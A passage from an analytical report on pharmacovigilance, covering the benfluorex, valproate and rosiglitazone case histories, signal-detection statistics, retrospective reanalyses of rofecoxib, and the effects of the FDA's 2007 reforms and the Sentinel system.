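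Servier maintained throughout that benfluorex was a distinct kind of molecule with its own effects on fats and sugars. In 2009, when its own trial showed valve abnormalities, the company proposed keeping the drug for specialists to prescribe with regular heart scans. In their second report of 2011, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament*, Bensadon, Marie and Morelle cited studies that attributed between 500 and 2,000 deaths to benfluorex. A Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter in 2021, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2023.

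### Valproate in pregnancy

Valproate is a highly effective epilepsy drug, and some patients do well on no other drug. According to the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *First Do No Harm* (2020), about 10% of children whose mothers take it during pregnancy have physical birth defects, and about 40% have developmental delay or autism. Baroness Cumberlege led the two-year review for the British government, and her panel thought 20,000 a reasonable estimate of the number of people affected in the UK. Most of the dates below come from the accompanying *Sodium Valproate Timeline* (2020).

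| Date | Evidence, and who had it | What they concluded | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British regulators had animal studies suggesting a risk of birth defects | They licensed valproate for one year, in specialist centres only | Regulators |
| 1974 | They had more animal studies but almost no data on pregnant women | They granted a full licence and told doctors to reserve the drug for severe or resistant epilepsy in women of childbearing age | Regulators and doctors |
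| Late 1982 | Regulators and the manufacturer had French data linking valproate to spina bifida | Regulators found the evidence insufficient and told doctors to monitor pregnancies carefully | Regulators, the manufacturer and doctors |
| 1989 | They had several further studies | A new data sheet for doctors put the risk of spina bifida and similar defects at about 1% | Doctors, by telling patients |
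| 2003 to 2010 | They had studies of the children's development | They added developmental delay, lower verbal IQ and autism to the information for doctors | Regulators and doctors |
| 2018 | European regulators had reviewed all the evidence | They barred valproate for women who could become pregnant, unless the women joined a pregnancy prevention programme | Regulators and doctors |

Regulators had good reasons for doubt about valproate in 1982. Women with epilepsy are more likely than other women to have a baby with malformations, whether or not they take medicine, and many of those on valproate also took other epilepsy drugs. The published cases also exaggerated the risk. The epilepsy specialist Peter Jeavons collected 196 pregnancies with known outcomes, in which nine babies (4.6%) had spina bifida or similar defects. He pointed out that doctors are less likely to report a normal baby,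 and later estimates put the risk at 1% to 2%. A frightening warning could also do harm if it led women to stop taking the drug, because a seizure can deprive the foetus of oxygen.

None of this justified keeping the possibility from patients. In 1973 the government's advisers considered a warning about epilepsy drugs in general. The main committee worried about "fruitless anxiety". Its sub-committee on adverse reactions recommended warning doctors in writing but keeping the information out of the packaging, "so that there would be no danger of patients seeing it". The first valproate leaflet, in 1989, told women to speak to their doctor if they were likely to become pregnant but did not mention birth defects. The 1994 leaflet gave a 1% risk of spina bifida but did not make clear that the drug was responsible. In 2005 doctors could read about lower verbal IQ, but the patient leaflet mentioned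 only that some children might need extra educational support.

Sanofi, which had bought the original manufacturer, told the inquiry that doctors had feared a list of side effects would lead patients to stop treatment or change their dose on their own. That fear was reasonable for a drug that prevents seizures. But the policy depended on doctors passing on the warning, and many women told the inquiry that their doctors had not.

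Doctors first received a figure for the risk of spina bifida six and a half years after the French report of October 1982. A programme meant to ensure that every woman taking the drug knew the risk came more than 35 years after that report.

Under that programme, hundreds of babies a year were still being born after exposure to valproate in the womb, according to estimates that Cumberlege's panel cited in 2020. The UK regulator, the MHRA, later reviewed the drug again, partly out of concern that doctors were not consistently following the programme's conditions, and brought in further measures in January 2024. Two specialists must now review the case before anyone under 55 starts the drug (NHS Somerset, 2025).

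Compensation has moved even more slowly. Cumberlege's panel had recommended the post of Patient Safety Commissioner for England, which Henrietta Hughes holds. In February 2024 she called for a two-stage redress scheme, as Bone reports in *Patient safety commissioner still waiting for response on valproate redress, conference hears* (2026). In June 2026 she used her legal powers to demand the government's plans by mid-July. The government replied on 2 December with neither a decision nor a firm timetable, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026).

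### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone (Avandia) is a diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Nobody disputed that it can cause heart failure. The argument was over whether it also causes heart attacks.

| Date | Evidence, and who had it | What they concluded | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | GSK gave the FDA a pooled analysis of its trials showing about 30% more heart problems from poor blood supply | The FDA began its own analysis | GSK and the FDA |
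| May 2007 | The cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials | They found 43% higher odds of a heart attack | GSK, the FDA and doctors |
| July 2007 | The FDA's outside advisers had both analyses | They voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk, and 22 to 1 to keep it on sale | The FDA, which added a prominent warning in November |
| September 2010 | American and European regulators also had RECORD, a large GSK trial | The FDA restricted the drug; EMA recommended suspending it | Both |
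| November 2013 | The FDA had an independent re-examination of RECORD | It found no increased risk of heart attack compared with standard diabetes drugs, and lifted most restrictions | The FDA |

The 2007 warning about rosiglitazone had weaknesses. It came from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials, and was based on 86 heart attacks among patients taking the drug and 72 in a somewhat smaller comparison group. Most of the trials were short, and the researchers who ran them had not set out to count heart attacks. The confidence interval for the increase in the odds of a heart attack ran from 3% to 98%. Other statisticians used different methods, some of which included the trials where nobody had a heart attack, and found smaller increases that chance could explain.

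RECORD was inconclusive. Patients on rosiglitazone had 14% more heart attacks than patients on other diabetes drugs, but the confidence interval ran from 20% fewer to 63% more, which included both no effect and the 43% increase from the meta-analysis. Doctors and patients in the trial knew who was taking which drug, and some FDA reviewers suspected this had affected which heart attacks the investigators recorded. In July 2010 the FDA asked its advisers again. Twelve wanted to withdraw the drug, ten to restrict it, seven to strengthen the warnings, and three to change nothing.

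Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the trial's records without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and got almost the same result as GSK. This removed much of the suspicion of bias. But the re-examination added no patients, so a moderate increase in heart attacks is still possible. The FDA's 2013 decision therefore does not show that the 2007 warning was wrong.

More evidence would not necessarily have brought agreement sooner. Onakpoya and colleagues studied drugs withdrawn because of deaths and found that 83% of the withdrawals were based on case reports. Regulators in Europe and the United States had randomised trials, cohort studies and a systematic review of rosiglitazone, but still reached different decisions.

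People who doubted the rosiglitazone warning could give specific reasons, and a trial that might change their minds was already under way. Merck had no comparable trial to test its naproxen explanation. The harm done by wrongly restricting a drug also matters. Most people with diabetes could switch from rosiglitazone to another drug, so restricting it on weak evidence did them fairly little harm. For some people with epilepsy, giving up valproate would mean more seizures.

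### Reasons that recur

The warnings about rofecoxib and valproate were easier to discount because each drug's apparent harm had another possible explanation that nobody tested properly at the time. With valproate, epilepsy itself, or the genes behind it, might have caused the malformations. In 1980 the government's advisers considered a study of medicines and birth defects, but the health department could not fund it. The advisers later ran a general study of mothers' drug histories, and agreed in December 1982 that epilepsy drugs needed specific research. A British register of pregnancies in women with epilepsy opened only in 1996, as a research project with limited money. Until then, regulators could still accurately say that the evidence was unclear.

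Unclear evidence usually counted in the drug's favour. Bensadon and colleagues found that French committees accepted a drug's benefits easily but wanted strong scientific certainty before they accepted a risk. They wrote that the July 2009 decision to wait for more studies gave the benefit of the doubt to the medicine rather than the patient. Onakpoya and colleagues quote a well-known version of the precautionary principle that places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, which for a medicine means the company. The many withdrawals based on case reports suggest that regulators sometimes work this way. France's committees could have done so with benfluorex, whose benefit they themselves thought minimal.

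Warnings may also be discounted because the people who approve a drug help decide whether to remove it. Bensadon and colleagues report that the French committee felt that withdrawing an authorisation was like going back on its word. Some American researchers have proposed giving safety decisions to an independent group, while others would rather strengthen the FDA's own monitoring. The benfluorex case offers only limited support for independence. A separate French commission judged in 1999 that the drug's medical benefit was too small to justify public reimbursement, but it could only advise ministers. They put off the decision, and public insurance kept paying for the drug for another ten years.

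Companies also supplied much of the evidence about their own drugs. Between 1987 and 2001 French assessors repeatedly found that benfluorex did little for diabetes, but delayed applying their decisions because Servier promised new studies. In 2001 Servier proposed a trial with heart scans, but as far as the inspectors could tell, the company never ran it. Much of the pressure that ended sales came from outsiders, including Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and Alain Weil, a doctor at the national health insurer.

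But company evidence did not always delay action. Servier's own trial helped end sales of benfluorex, and GSK's analysis of rosiglitazone found an effect in the same direction as the independent analysis. In June 1988 Sanofi applied to strengthen the pregnancy warnings on valproate, and the British health department refused. Two months later the department itself asked for those changes on some versions of the drug.

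Officials sometimes lacked the legal power they needed, most clearly when the FDA could not order a warning on rofecoxib. In 1976, British government advisers noted that they would have restricted valproate to specialists, at least at first, if the law had allowed it. The French agency had the power to withdraw benfluorex, but Bensadon and colleagues describe it as overworked, making 80,000 decisions a year, and afraid of lawsuits from companies, problems that more legal power would not have fixed.

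Doctors and officials also dismissed what patients told them. Cumberlege's panel met more than 700 people, mostly women, about valproate, pelvic mesh implants and hormone pregnancy tests. Several women on valproate said they had asked whether it could harm a baby, and that doctors had told them it was safe. One nurse practitioner had long suspected that the drug had harmed her child, but doctors always told her she was wrong.

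Such dismissals can hurt people and also slow detection, because spontaneous reports depend on someone suspecting the drug. By 1989, British regulators had received only 26 reports of spina bifida in babies whose mothers had taken valproate. Doctors find it even harder to connect developmental problems with a pregnancy years earlier, so a parent may well be the first to suspect the link.

A parent's suspicion can also be wrong. People who come forward to an inquiry mostly believe that a product harmed them, but their accounts alone cannot show that it did. The same panel heard from many families who blamed hormone pregnancy tests for birth defects. Expert groups have disagreed about whether the tests caused the defects, and the panel left that question open.

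### Warnings that proved wrong

Governments rarely open an inquiry when a regulator ignores a warning and the drug turns out to be safe. Case histories therefore come almost entirely from warnings that proved right, a weakness they share with lists of withdrawn drugs. Bensadon and colleagues knew about the deaths that followed when they read the 1999 memo, but the official who left it unanswered did not.

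A mistaken warning can deprive patients of a treatment, as apparently happened with Debendox, a medicine for nausea in early pregnancy. Doctors and parents reported malformed babies, much as they did with valproate. Studies found no connection, but the manufacturer stopped production in 1983. The British committee hearing about valproate in those years was also dealing with Debendox. If it had believed every reported cluster of birth defects, it would have been right about valproate but apparently wrong about Debendox.

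We cannot tell from these four histories how often an untested rival explanation or a high burden of proof leads to a bad decision, since regulators presumably also accept rival explanations that are true. To find out, researchers would need to follow warnings from the start, as they can with the FDA's quarterly lists, and record why officials accepted or discounted each one.

One study of the FDA avoids part of this problem by starting from approvals instead of disasters. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) examined all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. For 42 of them, FDA reviewers had disagreed about some aspect of the approval, such as whether to approve the drug, how safe it was or which patients should get it. The study then counted new or stronger label warnings,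 public safety communications and safety withdrawals after approval.

Eadie and colleagues found that the FDA later took at least one safety action for 38% of the drugs with a disagreement and 62% of the others, a relative risk of 0.61 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.92). If the FDA often overruled reviewers who had correctly foreseen a danger, we would expect the disputed drugs to have the higher rate.

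Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement leads the FDA to take precautions early. In support of this, 48% of the disputed drugs carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, when they went on sale, compared with 31% of the others. Boxed warnings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even if no drug with one ever needed a later safety action, the 17-point difference in boxed warnings could account for at most 17 of the 24 points between the two groups. Reviewers may have secured other precautions too, such as a narrower group of patients. The FDA may also be slower to act on a risk it has already argued about, in which case fewer safety actions would not mean fewer harms.

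## Could the harms have been detected earlier? Reanalyses of old data

In the four histories, companies and regulators discounted or disputed warnings. Researchers have also asked whether the warnings could have come sooner. They take old reports, trial results or health records, add the data in date order, and note when the harm would first have been apparent. Rofecoxib is a common test case because the date of every important decision about it is public.

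### How disproportionality analysis works

A database of spontaneous reports does not show how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate the rate of a reaction from it. Disproportionality analysis instead compares reports with other reports. The simplest version, the proportional reporting ratio, needs four counts, shown here for an invented arthritis drug.

| | Reports of liver damage | All other reports |
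|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 20 | b = 480 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 198,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Liver damage accounts for 20 of the arthritis drug's 500 reports (4%) and 2,000 of the other drugs' 200,000 reports (1%), so the ratio is 4.

Regulators then need a rule for deciding which ratios to investigate. One common rule requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Here the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.2, so the rule flags the drug. It would also flag the drug with only 3 liver reports among 75, because the interval would then run from 1.3 to about 12. A stricter rule would miss that early hint but would also give staff fewer harmless combinations to check. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* (Kurz, 2017) describes this as a balance between how early signals are detected, how many there are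 and the resources available. But the balance isn't fixed. After the EMA changed its statistic and thresholds in 2016, early results showed fewer false positives and more validated signals.

The ratio can change even when the drug's risk does not, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver damage. If doctors stopped reporting the drug's milder side effects, and its total fell from 500 reports to 250, the same 20 liver reports would give a ratio of 8. The result also depends on who sends the reports. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (Sohn, 2026) describes an analysis of tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, for which consumers had sent 92% of the reports. A signal for a fast heartbeat appeared in some analyses of all the reports, but not in analyses of reports from health professionals alone.

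### A test on Europe's own database

Alvarez, Hidalgo and colleagues tested the three-report rule on EudraVigilance data in the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). They took 405 medically important reactions added to the product information of 191 medicines between September 2003 and March 2007, and checked whether the rule would have flagged each one before the usual methods did.

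The rule flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged another 79 later and did not flag the remaining 109 at all during the study. If we count the gain for those two groups as zero, the average gain across all the reactions falls to about 1.3 years. This is an upper limit on the time saved, because a flag only marks a reaction for staff to review, and with just three reports they might well have decided to wait for more.

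Alvarez and colleagues also counted the extra work, which is rare in reanalyses. The rule produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or about seven for every reaction it caught early. Many of the other flags, though probably not all, were false alarms. Doing seven assessments to learn about a serious reaction two years sooner seems reasonable. But the rule missed almost half the reactions or flagged them late, and the researchers could find no clear explanation for 77 of those 188 failures. They recommended using it alongside the older methods.

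### Why reports come late or not at all

Disproportionality analysis can only use the reports that people send. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) is still the standard systematic estimate of how many reactions go unreported. It pooled studies in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. At that rate, about 50 patients would have to suffer a reaction before a regulator received three reports of it.

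If doctors under-report every reaction to the same degree, they delay the signal but do not distort the ratio. Halving all four counts in the table, for example, leaves the ratio at 4. The ratio is distorted when doctors overlook a particular reaction to one drug more often than they overlook other reactions. If they suspected the arthritis drug in only 5 of the 20 liver cases and blamed alcohol for the rest, the drug would have 5 liver reports among 485, the ratio would be about 1, and the signal would disappear.

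Something like this probably happened with rofecoxib. Heart attacks are common in older people, and Patadia and colleagues point out that the rheumatic diseases doctors prescribed the drug for also raise the risk. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had tied under-reporting closely to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. But campaigns to encourage reporting can't do much about cases like this, because even a conscientious doctor who knows the rules won't report a reaction she doesn't suspect.

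#### How much late reporting costs

Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, tried to measure how much late reports delay signals. They chose six reactions from the FDA's database. The three that were already on the drug's label at launch produced signals within 2 to 10 months, while the other three took 18 to 44 months.

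Doctors and patients also reported the unlisted reactions more slowly. The median time from the reaction to the report was 173 to 328 days, depending on the drug, compared with 99 to 126 days for listed reactions. Hashiguchi and colleagues then recalculated the signal dates as if every late report had reached the FDA 15 days after the reaction. The results below use the proportional reporting ratio.

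| Drug and unlisted reaction | Actual time from launch to signal | Time if reports had taken 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (an antibiotic), liver injury | 21–23 months | 9–11 months |
| Varenicline (for quitting smoking), suicidal behaviour | 19–21 months | 7–9 months |
| Exenatide (for diabetes), pancreatitis | 42–44 months | 3–5 months |

These gains are much too large, at least for varenicline. The FDA issued its first alert about varenicline and suicidal behaviour in November 2007. Only two of the 123 reports arrived before that quarter, and the rule requires three. The hypothetical signal in late 2006 therefore depends on reports that the FDA received around the time of its alert or later. Moving those reports back to 2006 assumes that people would have suspected the drug a year before the alert.

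The exenatide estimate has a similar weakness, since 284 of its 328 reports arrived in or after the quarter of the first alert. The telithromycin estimate is more believable because six reports of liver injury had arrived before the quarter of the FDA's advisory, and one of the three statistics the researchers tried had already given a signal.

#### Reports that follow the publicity

The same thing happened with rofecoxib on a larger scale. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase and found that heart-attack reports crossed their threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The count kept growing, with large batches of new reports in 2006 and 2008, and reached 2,422 by the end of 2010.

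Of those reports, 93% described heart attacks from before the withdrawal, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone took rofecoxib afterwards. The later batches were therefore mostly about old heart attacks, which people had connected with the drug only once it was in the news. Patadia and colleagues suggest that lawsuits may have prompted some of the reports.

They may also have dated the VigiBase signal too late. They searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two rarer terms, but not for plain "myocardial infarction", which has a separate code. The first report they found dates from late 2003, more than four years after launch. That is late for such a widely used drug, so there were probably earlier reports under the plain term.

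Publicity about one drug can also hide the same harm in another. Suppose a scandal about another medicine leads 2,000 people to report liver damage from it. In the table, c rises from 2,000 to 4,000, and liver damage now makes up 2% of the other drugs' reports instead of 1%. The arthritis drug's ratio drops from 4 to about 2, although nothing about the drug has changed.

### Pooling the rofecoxib trials

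After VIGOR, regulators lacked a way to test Merck's naproxen explanation. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, asked whether the other trials could have provided one. They carried out a cumulative meta-analysis, adding the trials in the order their results became available and recalculating the total each time.

By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among the 20,742 patients in the trials. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of patients in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3), and later trials hardly changed this figure. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

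Their result is less independent of VIGOR than it looks, because that trial supplied nearly half of the 52 heart attacks. When they separated the trials by comparison group, the relative risk was 2.9 against naproxen but only 1.04 against placebo. This pattern fits Merck's explanation, but there were so few heart attacks in the placebo trials that the confidence interval for the placebo estimate ran from 0.34 to 3.12, and chance could easily account for the difference between the groups.

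Jüni and colleagues tested Merck's explanation more directly by pooling 11 observational studies of naproxen. Naproxen appeared to prevent about 14% of heart attacks, far too few to explain the VIGOR result. This convincingly answers Merck, but ten of the 11 studies came out in 2002 or later. Someone doing the same analysis in December 2000 would have seen the raised risk but could not have ruled out Merck's explanation.

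Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen problem by using only Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials. According to HealthDay, 21 of these had finished by December 2000, and patients on rofecoxib had 2.18 times the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events of those on placebo. So few events had occurred that chance could still explain the difference. The rate was 1.35 times as high by June 2001, on the edge of statistical significance, then 1.39 times by April 2002 and 1.43 times by September 2004. The later estimates were lower than the first, but the evidence for some increase grew stronger as data accumulated.

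Placebo-controlled trials contained evidence of harm about three years before the withdrawal, but outsiders could not have assembled it because six of the trials were unpublished and became known only through litigation, MDedge reported. Those six contained 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. MDedge also noted that all the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. That work gave them access to the data. Their interest in the result is a reason to want someone else to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

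### Searching health records

Health records list prescriptions and heart attacks even if no doctor has connected the two. Patadia and colleagues used seven European databases covering about 30 million people. For each quarter, they estimated how much more often people had heart attacks while taking rofecoxib than while not taking it. They treated a doubling of the rate as a signal, unless a further check suggested that doctors had prescribed the drug for early symptoms of the heart attack itself.

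Rofecoxib use in these databases began in the second quarter of 2000. By the third quarter, the relative risk was 4.5 (confidence interval 2.8 to 6.7). It rose to 4.8 in the fourth quarter, fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001, and eventually settled around 2. The signal appeared about four years before the one in VigiBase. Patadia and colleagues add that researchers would have needed six months to a year to obtain the data, so they could realistically have detected the signal in 2001.

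They also warn that their method does not correct for confounding, meaning other differences between people who take a drug and people who don't. Their own figures suggest how much this might matter. In 2000 the databases recorded 49 heart attacks in 5,562 person-years on rofecoxib, or about 9 per 1,000 people per year. Jüni and colleagues give a typical rate of 1.45 per 1,000 for the comparison groups in trials, but 11.6 for middle-aged and elderly patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme. If the first Europeans to take rofecoxib were as ill as the Tennessee patients, they could have had 49 heart attacks even if the drug had no effect. We would expect the fall from 4.8 to 2 if doctors gave the new drug to their sickest patients first, although the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain it.

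An early signal from these records would still have been useful in 2001, because it came from comparing rofecoxib users with people not taking the drug. Merck could not have explained it by saying that naproxen protects the heart. The company could still have said that rofecoxib users were sicker to begin with, and this method could not have shown whether they were.

#### Better study designs

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) dealt with confounding more carefully in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*. They searched the records of British general practitioners for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure among people who had been prescribed rofecoxib at least once. In a case–control analysis, they compared 3,218 patients who had such an event with similar patients who had not. In a case-crossover analysis, they compared the three months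 before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, which removes any difference between patients that stays constant.

The case-crossover analysis gave a signal in May 2001, two years after the British launch, with a relative risk of 3.9. The case–control analysis took three years. Its estimate was nearly 1.5 after both two and three years, but at two years there were too few cases to exclude chance. A signal in May 2002 would have come a month after the FDA and Merck agreed on a label warning, so in the United States it would only have strengthened the argument for withdrawal.

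The faster method can overstate a drug's risk while its use is growing, a problem that is worst in the drug's first years. When more people take a drug every month, a patient is more likely to be on it just before a heart attack than a year earlier, even if the drug is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates their estimate, and the relative risk fell to 1.8 when calculated over the whole period. They also cite a Danish study that found a signal after 1.5 years with a design meant to correct for such trends, and after 3.5 years with an ordinary comparison of users and non-users.

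| Reanalysis of rofecoxib | Data | When the risk first stood out | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jüni and colleagues | 18 trials | End of 2000 | Nearly half the heart attacks came from VIGOR |
| Ross and colleagues | 30 placebo-controlled trials | About June 2001 | Outsiders did not have all the data |
| Patadia and colleagues | European health records | Late 2000, or 2001 with time to obtain data | No correction for confounding |
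| Patadia and colleagues | VigiBase | Late 2004 | Narrow search terms |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues, case-crossover | British health records | May 2001 | Rising use inflates the estimate |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues, case–control | British health records | May 2002 | Other differences between patients may remain |

Several teams, using different data and methods with different weaknesses, estimated that the harm from rofecoxib could have been detected in 2000 or 2001. A determined analyst with access to the data could therefore probably have found good evidence against the drug two or three years before its withdrawal.

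### The advantage of knowing the answer

That analyst would have had to know which drug and which harm to check. The researchers in the table already knew that the drug was rofecoxib and the harm was heart attacks. An agency screening health records in 2000 would have applied the same threshold to hundreds of drugs and hundreds of conditions, and someone would have had to check every combination that crossed it. If 10,000 harmless combinations each had a 2.5% chance of crossing, there would be about 250 false alarms. Patadia and colleagues did not count how many other combinations crossed their threshold in the third quarter of 2000, so we can't tell whether rofecoxib would have stood out.

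Hindsight also helps analysts choose which outcome to examine. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues pooled, patients on rofecoxib had more than twice the risk of a heart attack, but about the same risk of a stroke (relative risk 1.02) and no clear increase in cardiovascular deaths (0.79, with a very wide confidence interval). A careful analyst in 2000 could have chosen deaths as the main outcome because they are the hardest to misdiagnose, and would then have found no clear sign of harm.

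Someone who expects a pattern may also accept one that is too strong for the drugs alone to explain. *The Tell-Tale Heart* used hospital data to show that stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, and that they rose and fell with prescriptions of rofecoxib and the related drug celecoxib. If these drugs double the risk, an 18.5% rise would require nearly one in five of the people at risk of a heart attack to be taking one. Something else probably contributed to the rise.

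Reanalyses can also be misleading because the data include reports made after the harm was known. Today's VigiBase contains an enormous signal for rofecoxib, made up largely of reports that people sent because of the withdrawal. *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data* compared health records with spontaneous reports on known reactions. With all the data collected to date, spontaneous reports did better at both finding real reactions and ignoring false ones. When the researchers used only data from before regulators had acted, performance changed and depended on the type of reaction.

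#### What happened when the answer was unknown

Pilot studies in which nobody knew the answer beforehand have been much less impressive. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, describe one that screened British primary care records and reviewed about 500 statistical signals. Reviewers closed more than 400 at validation. They assessed a few of the rest and found some late diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, but no new adverse reactions. The FDA screened records for three drugs, including semaglutide, and found no new signals. The European project that supplied Patadia's health records found that screening such records gave more false positives than screening spontaneous reports.

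Norén and colleagues also report that only 2.9% of more than 2,400 signals published between 1986 and 2019, or about 70, rested on epidemiological data. In most of those cases, researchers had used the data to check a suspicion raised by a trial or case reports, so very few signals started with a search of health records.

This figure may understate how useful health records are for detection, because most agencies and companies have relied on case reports for decades and hardly ever screened records routinely. The pilots are better evidence, but they are few and small, and a search for new reactions to well-studied drugs may fail because there is nothing left to find. Records may also be good at detecting the occasional case like rofecoxib, where a widely used drug raises the risk of a common illness, but poor at detecting most other harms. A pilot with three drugs would probably not include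 such a case.

A fairer test would fix the method and threshold in advance and use only the data an agency had on each date. It would also include drugs that turned out to be safe, such as Debendox, whose birth-defect reports might well have crossed a threshold. Few researchers have done even part of this. *Epidemiological surveillance of drug safety using cumulative sequential analysis* found only 11 studies that analysed health records at successive points in time, as an agency would have to.

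## Which reforms and monitoring systems have shortened the delay for medicines

After Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Congress gave the FDA new powers over medicines already on sale, and a few years later the EU set up its safety committee. Lawmakers hoped both reforms would make regulators act sooner. Researchers have compared the timing before and after the American reform, but the results are ambiguous. Some of the quickest responses on record involve vaccines, which regulators monitor differently from most other medicines.

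### The 2007 reform in the United States

Before 2007 the FDA could ask a company to study a drug already on sale, but could not require it to. American Medical News (2007) reported that companies had agreed to hundreds of studies that stayed pending indefinitely. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency require such studies and order label changes once it had evidence of a safety risk.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, compared 164 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and March 2008 with 396 approved from then until the end of 2019. They followed all 560 until the end of 2024 and recorded when the FDA first took a safety action, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety communication. The FDA took at least one such action for 130 of the drugs.

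After adjusting for differences between the drugs, the estimated time ratio was 0.40, meaning that the time to the first action was 40% as long after the reform. An action that would once have come after ten years would come after four. But the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.07, or from an 85% cut in the delay to a 7% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant. The reform may still have shortened the delay, since most of the interval is below 1, but the study was too small to settle the question.

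The study's design may also have hidden part of an effect. Doernberg and colleagues grouped drugs by approval date, so a drug approved in 2006 counts as pre-reform even though the FDA could use its new powers on it from 2008. They also left out ordinary label changes, although these are the FDA's most common response to a safety signal and the new powers let it order them.

But the estimate of 0.40 depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw counts, the FDA took a safety action within five years for 21% of the drugs approved before the reform and 14% of those approved after it. If the FDA had simply acted sooner, that share should have risen.

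#### The fall from 3.1 to 1.8 years

Among drugs with a safety action within five years of approval, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall (p = 0.004), but the comparison leaves out the drugs with no such action, about five in every six. The median could have fallen because early actions became more common or because later ones became rarer. We can estimate how much each change contributed using the medians and quartiles that Doernberg and colleagues report.

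| First safety action | Drugs approved before the reform | Drugs approved after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years of approval | About 5% | 7% to 11% |
| Between 2 and 5 years | About 16% | 4% to 7% |
| Total within 5 years | 21% | 14% |

Early actions probably became somewhat more common, although the 5% is only eight or nine drugs. The larger change was that actions in the third to fifth years became much rarer. The FDA may have put more warnings on labels at approval, leaving less to add later. Companies may also have launched more drugs for rare diseases, which have few users. Among drugs approved after October 2013, those for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach a first safety action. Or the FDA may have missed harms it would once have caught.

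When the FDA required a safety study at a drug's approval, it took about a third as long to first act on that drug as it did on other drugs. The studies may have found harms sooner, but the FDA requires them when it already suspects a problem, so it would probably have acted early on many of these drugs anyway.

The power to order label changes has worked quickly in at least one recent case. On 16 May 2025 the FDA told the maker of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, that the label needed new safety information. It approved the new label 82 days later (Prasad, *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, 2025). By comparison, rofecoxib's label changed 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR results.

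### Sentinel

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system for active surveillance, which means searching health records for harms without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, has been in full use since 2016. It relies mainly on insurance claims, which show what care a patient received but often lack clinical detail. Each insurer keeps its own data, in a format common to all of them. To answer a question, Sentinel's staff send the insurers a program to run on their data and then combine the totals. In April 2024 the system was receiving new data on about 129 million people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

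The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to check suspicions raised elsewhere. In one case, staff read a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker (a type of heart drug). They used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar dropped. The FDA combined the results with spontaneous reports and poison-centre data, and approved a warning for all beta-blockers.

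Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel results contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal, and in 17 studies they helped the FDA decide that no action was needed. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, lists 784 completed analyses since 2016 and 12 label changes. That is about one label change per 65 analyses, but one question can take several analyses, and a reassuring answer is also useful.

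Sentinel has also helped to remove restrictions. From 2015, a US programme required documented blood tests for patients on clozapine. In November 2024, after seeing Sentinel data and other evidence, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025.

#### How long an answer takes

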